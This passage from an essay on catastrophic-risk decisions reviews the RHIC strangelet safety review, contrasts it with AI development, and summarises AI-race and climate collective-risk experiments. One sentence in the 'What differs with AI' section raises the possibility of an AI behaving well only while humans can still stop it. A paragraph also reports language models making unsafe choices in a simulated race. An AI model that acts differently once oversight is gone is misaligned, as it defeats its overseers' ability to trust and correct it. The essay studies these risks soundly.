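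A strangelet is a hypothetical small lump of strange matter, which might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet could attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had consumed the Earth, while a positively charged one would be harmless because it would repel them.

The laboratory asked four physicists to review the danger, including Wilczek himself (*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, 2016) and Wit Busza, who led one of the experiments planned for the collider. In the revised version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues conclude that well-established physics firmly excludes a disaster. A dangerous strangelet would have to be stable, survive at a very small size, carry a negative charge and form in this kind of collision, and they consider each of these unlikely.

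Jaffe and colleagues also use evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface, and the Moon has survived. The collider would produce about 200 billion gold collisions in ten years. But the comparison depends on assumptions about how strangelets form. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) found assumptions under which the Moon's survival would not show that the collider was safe, so in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* they relied instead on the rarity of exploding stars. Other physicists then found assumptions under which the argument from stars also fails. Jaffe and colleagues reply that no limit on the risk is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily poor physics.

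Kent mainly criticizes how the two groups interpreted their limits. He multiplies each limit by the 6 billion people then alive. The table applies his method to four of the limits.

| Evidence | Risk over ten years is below | Expected deaths are below |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, main result | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| The Moon, more cautious assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
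| The Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz called their main upper limit on the risk that the collider would kill everyone "safe and stringent". Multiplying that limit by the world's population gives at most 120 expected deaths. Kent replies that the American government would never have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. According to a magazine report that Kent cites, De Rújula thought it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population.

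The Brookhaven reviewers made a worse mistake. The first version of their report put the most cautious limit on the risk at about 1 in 10,000 and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent guesses that they were thinking of a collider almost certain to destroy the Earth. In that case, cosmic rays would have had about 10,000 chances to destroy the Moon, and its survival would be extremely unlikely. But if the collider had a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. After Kent objected, the reviewers withdrew the remark and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable. Kent found that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version in April 2003.

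Kent uses British rules for nuclear waste as a benchmark. They aim to keep the yearly risk of killing a handful of people below one in a million. He finds that, to be consistent with those rules, the yearly risk of killing everyone would have to be far below 1 in 10¹⁵, and another ten million times smaller if future generations count as well.

His figures are upper limits, not estimates, and he accepts that the true risk may be exactly zero. So the theoretical case for safety could be sound even though the reviewers misread their own numbers. But the laboratory used those numbers to reassure people, and the mistake gives outsiders a reason to want a second opinion on the theory too.

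Some of those involved at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent answers that a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not be excused on the grounds that everyone dies eventually. He wants experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate, and society to agree beforehand on how much risk is acceptable.

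No race forced Brookhaven to hurry. A year's delay would have cost money and perhaps meant losing some discoveries, and Kent thinks more research could have made the limits much tighter. The physicists and their families would also have died in a disaster, but that didn't make them check the arithmetic, probably because they were already sure there was no risk.

### What differs with AI

Physicists could calculate the danger of igniting the air because they knew which quantities mattered. A fire goes out if it loses energy faster than it produces it. Nobody has an equivalent test for a superintelligence, so Amodei's odds of disaster are a judgement. There has also been no natural experiment, as there was on the Moon. Researchers can study weaker AI systems, but a system that behaves well when people can still stop it may behave differently when they can't.

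Two of the dangers would also have arisen at a known moment, so Compton could wait for an answer before the test, and Brookhaven could wait before turning on its machine. But AI developers train one system after another without knowing which will be the first that could kill everyone, which makes a limit like Compton's hard to apply.

Governments controlled all three decisions. Compton worked for a government project, and nobody on it had a financial stake in the bomb. Kennedy and Khrushchev could order ships to turn around within hours. But companies in at least two countries make most of the decisions about AI, and their leaders could become enormously rich or powerful if they win. Like Brookhaven, though, AI companies largely choose who examines their work and how much the examiners may see.

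### Only survivors can look back

All three decisions ended without a catastrophe, but if one had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to write about it. Even if each had carried a one-in-three chance of killing everyone, there would have been about a 30% chance of surviving all three, and the survivors would see the same record of success. The record therefore can't show that the people in charge were careful enough.

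Near misses are more useful, because people live to describe them. Evidence from places whose destruction we would survive, such as distant stars, is also more useful. But a near miss may stay secret for decades, as the one on the submarine did, and a dangerous project that somebody quietly abandoned may leave no record.

Survivors of a crisis also choose what to reveal about it. Kennedy's promise to remove American missiles from Turkey stayed secret for years. Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, admitted in 1989 that he had removed the explicit account of the deal. In the meantime, many people had concluded from the crisis that the way to win a game of Chicken was to stand firm until the other side gave in.

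## What do experiments on shared and private disaster risk show?

People have made only a few decisions under a risk of universal ruin, and nobody can rerun them with a higher risk or a different rival. Experimenters can vary both the risk and the rival, but only in games where a disaster costs the players nothing more than money.

### A race between two companies

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment that most resembles an AI race, and reported it in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Players competed in pairs, each playing a company. In every round, both chose at the same time whether to develop their technology safely, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafely, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and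 each later one, so it should last nine rounds on average.

Players earned points worth £2 per 100. In each round, each player earned 1 point if both chose the safe option and 2 if both chose the unsafe one. If only one chose the unsafe option, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

Unsafe choices also put the winner at risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the winner had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen unsafely in every round faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had done so in half the rounds faced half that chance.

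Two players who always choose safely expect 59 points each, which is half the prize plus 1 point for each of nine rounds. Two who always choose unsafely each expect 68 points times the chance of avoiding a setback, so they do worse than two safe players once the maximum risk is above 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. In the table, racing means choosing unsafely in every round and pausing means choosing safely in every round.

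| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag Hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag Hunt |

With these payoffs, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51%, and none of the three groups played in that range.

Players could change their choice every round, which makes joint safety harder to maintain than it appears from the table. In a nine-round race, a player who chooses unsafely once against a rival who is always safe wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that choice creates a risk of only 10%, and the player's expected score is about 99 points instead of 59.

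### Copying a rival and falling behind

After the first round, players chose unsafely 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose safely more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people who accepted bigger gambles in a separate task would behave differently in the race. The data supported neither prediction.

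Players facing a 10% risk played significantly less safely than the others in a direct comparison. But the researchers added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group facing a 60% risk. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to gambling.

A rival's behaviour mattered more. The odds that a player would choose unsafely were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. People in a Stag Hunt would act this way if they had lost confidence in the other side, though they might also copy a rival out of anger.

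The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just chosen safely, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. When a player had just chosen unsafely and the rival safely, the pattern reversed, and players further ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafely again. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed. Stafford and colleagues' model gives a reason to expect laggards to take more risks, but this experiment adds only a little support.

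The players also responded to risk much less than selfish, calculating players would. Domingos and Han built a model in which strategies that earn more points become more common. When earnings strongly affect which strategies spread, the model predicts almost constant unsafe play at 10% and 60% risk and almost none at 90%. The model came close to the players' behavior only when Domingos and Han assumed that players responded weakly to the payoffs.

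### A disaster that spares the loser

Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback. A player who finishes behind keeps all their earnings from the rounds, however recklessly either side behaved. The experiment therefore tests a private risk, such as a company being ruined by its own product, rather than a catastrophe that kills both sides.

This lets a frightened player avoid the risk in a way that an AI race doesn't. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses unsafely. A player who does the same ties, with an expected score of 6.8 points. A player who chooses safely once and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind, and in a nine-round race keeps 16.6 points with no risk. Coming second would not protect a player if a setback wiped out both.

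The setback is also hardly worse than losing. Compared with a safe tie, which is worth 59 points, a player is 59 points worse off after a setback and 53.6 points worse off after always playing safe against an unsafe rival. Defeat is therefore about nine-tenths as bad as catastrophe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the enmity would be 0.96, close to the level at which fear of disaster stops restraining anyone. So the experiment can show how people race when disaster is only slightly worse than defeat, but not how they would race if they thought extinction was far worse.

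A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds of the same race. People chose unsafely 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%, and each model's races varied less than people's did. Telling a model to be more willing to take risks raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, could recall the rules 97% of the time but work out an expected payoff only 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues call their results exploratory. The results depend too much on the model and the wording for simulated players to stand in for executives.

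### When the whole group loses

Climate researchers have studied shared losses for longer. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game in which six students each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, each student can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reaches €120 by the end, everyone keeps whatever they have left. If it doesn't, everyone faces the same chance of losing the rest of their money.

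A fair share is €20 per player. The table shows what players expect if everyone pays that share and if nobody pays, and how many groups reached the target.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of disaster was 10%, the groups were right not to pay, because preventing the disaster cost more than the expected loss. At 90%, the game is a Stag Hunt if each player can only pay €20 or nothing. Paying is best if all the others pay, but nobody can reach the target alone. Half the groups still failed at this level of risk, although most of those that failed came close.

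One reason is that players could pay any amount up to €40. If one paid nothing, the other five could still reach the target by paying €24 each, and they would be better off keeping €16 for certain than risking everything. Each player could therefore hope that someone else would make up the difference, as in the game of Chicken. An AI company can make up for a reckless rival only if its own safety work also makes the rival's system safer, as in Grace's model.

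Milinski's groups responded strongly to the size of the risk, unlike the players in the race experiment. The two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure why, but one likely reason is that nobody in Milinski's game could win a prize by getting ahead. This matches Gan's model of AI companies, in which removing the contest for the prize eliminates most of the danger.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

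Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay, but AI developers don't know where the danger begins. Experiments suggest that this kind of uncertainty greatly harms cooperation. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups almost always avoided a dangerous threshold when they knew where it was, even if they were unsure how bad crossing it would be. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where it was.

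Barrett and Dannenberg predicted in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* that cooperation should succeed when uncertainty is below a dividing line and fail when it is above it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the test in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each player in a group of ten could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15.

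With a threshold of 150, ten players need to contribute fifteen chips each, including five expensive ones. Each then spends €6, gets €7.50 back and avoids the loss. A player who holds back even one chip saves €0.95 and costs everyone, including themselves, €15.

But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip lowers the chance of a loss by only about 1 percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who pays for it. Every chip also returns €0.05, so the player gets €0.20 for €1. The table shows the same calculation for the other ranges.

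| Where the threshold lies | Value of one more €1 chip to the player who buys it | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Groups avoided the loss only where the last chip was worth more than it cost, as the theory predicts. This result might not apply to someone who counts extinction as a huge loss. If missing the threshold cost each player €150 instead of €15, an extra chip would be worth €1.55 even in the widest range. A large enough loss can therefore make contributing worthwhile even when players don't know where the danger begins. But an AI company that counts only its lost profits is more like Barrett and Dannenberg's players.

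Companies might also learn more about the threshold as they approach it. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people from an Australian university, who played a version of Milinski's game in groups of six. Some groups knew that the target was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to $84–$156 did not help, but narrowing it to $108–$132 increased cooperation. Fewer groups also failed with the $108–$132 range, though the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

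Tan predicted that a limited AI disaster would not slow a race if all it did was make a catastrophe look worse. These results suggest that a disaster, or a better test, could still help if it showed developers quite precisely how close they were to the danger, but a vague warning would help much less. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see exactly where the safety threshold is, so real companies may find it harder to hold back than the model implies.

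Threshold experiments also give a reason to be cautious about promises. When players didn't know where the threshold was, they usually pledged less than the target they had proposed for the group, and then paid less than they had pledged. But in an experiment with a known threshold, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, unenforceable pledges greatly increased the chance of success. Three of the six players started out having paid nothing, while the other three had paid the maximum. The pledges helped because those who had paid nothing could signal that they would now pay more. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes another collective-risk game, in which messages helped cooperative players keep paying when their group was behind, but had no effect on people determined to pay nothing.

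### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

None of these games measures what people think of extinction itself. For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about it. They adapted a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people (80% of humanity in the study), and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone agrees that the third outcome is the worst. The question is whether the difference is bigger between the first and the second or between the second and the third.

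Only about 23% chose the second difference, meaning they thought extinction was uniquely bad. The others may simply have been counting deaths, since the first difference involves four times as many as the second. When the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, so there were fewer immediate deaths to think about, the share rose to about 47%. It was about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and about 77% when they said humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future.

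These answers suggest that people usually count the victims of extinction and forget about those who would have lived later, which is close to how Jones's planner treats it. They don't show indifference, since most people in the study thought humanity should prevent extinction. A leader who counted only the victims would still see 8 billion deaths as an enormous loss.

The answers also changed a good deal with the wording, so a president's view of how bad extinction would be may depend partly on whether the last briefing mentioned future generations. But the people in the study were judging what would be bad for the world, and they didn't have to give anything up, so someone could sincerely call extinction the worst possible outcome and still refuse to sacrifice a six-month lead to make it less likely.

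### From a few pounds to everyone's life

The most obvious weakness of these experiments is the tiny sums, such as Domingos and Han's £2 prize. In the simple models, though, the best choice depends on the ratio of loss to gain, not on the size of either. A bigger problem is that no ethical experiment can make the disaster hundreds of times as bad as winning is good. Milinski's players could lose at most the €40 they had just received, and they could spend the same money on preventing the loss. People who gamble with that much might refuse any bet that risked their children's lives.

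The differences between groups that played the same game under different conditions are more useful than the 56% rate of unsafe choices, which doesn't show how often an AI executive would cut corners. These differences suggest that knowing where the danger lies and being able to talk both make restraint easier.

The players were also very different from the people who run AI companies and countries. Hurlstone's players were 24 on average, and Domingos and Han's were 28. They were strangers and answered to nobody. Executives often know their rivals personally and can telephone them, which should make cooperation easier. But they may have been promoted because they took risks that paid off. In the race experiment, attitudes to gambling didn't predict unsafe choices, so bolder players might not have raced more. However, that experiment measured those attitudes with a single choice worth at most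 £1.40, which is weak evidence about people who have staked a career on being first.

Players also knew the exact risk because the experimenters told them. An executive has to estimate it, and motivated reasoning can lower the estimate. Pressure to race could therefore do more harm in a company than in a laboratory.

Researchers can sometimes recruit the people who make the real decisions. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* tested how negotiators at the 2015 Paris climate talks interpreted temperature projections, but not whether they would cooperate. Having AI executives and security officials play a race game with a risk of shared disaster, and varying how much worse the disaster was than losing, would be a better test than any experiment so far. But it would still be a game, and the players could try again. Anna Dreber, who wrote a commentary on Milinski's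 experiment, told IPS that groups that had failed could learn to do better if they played again.
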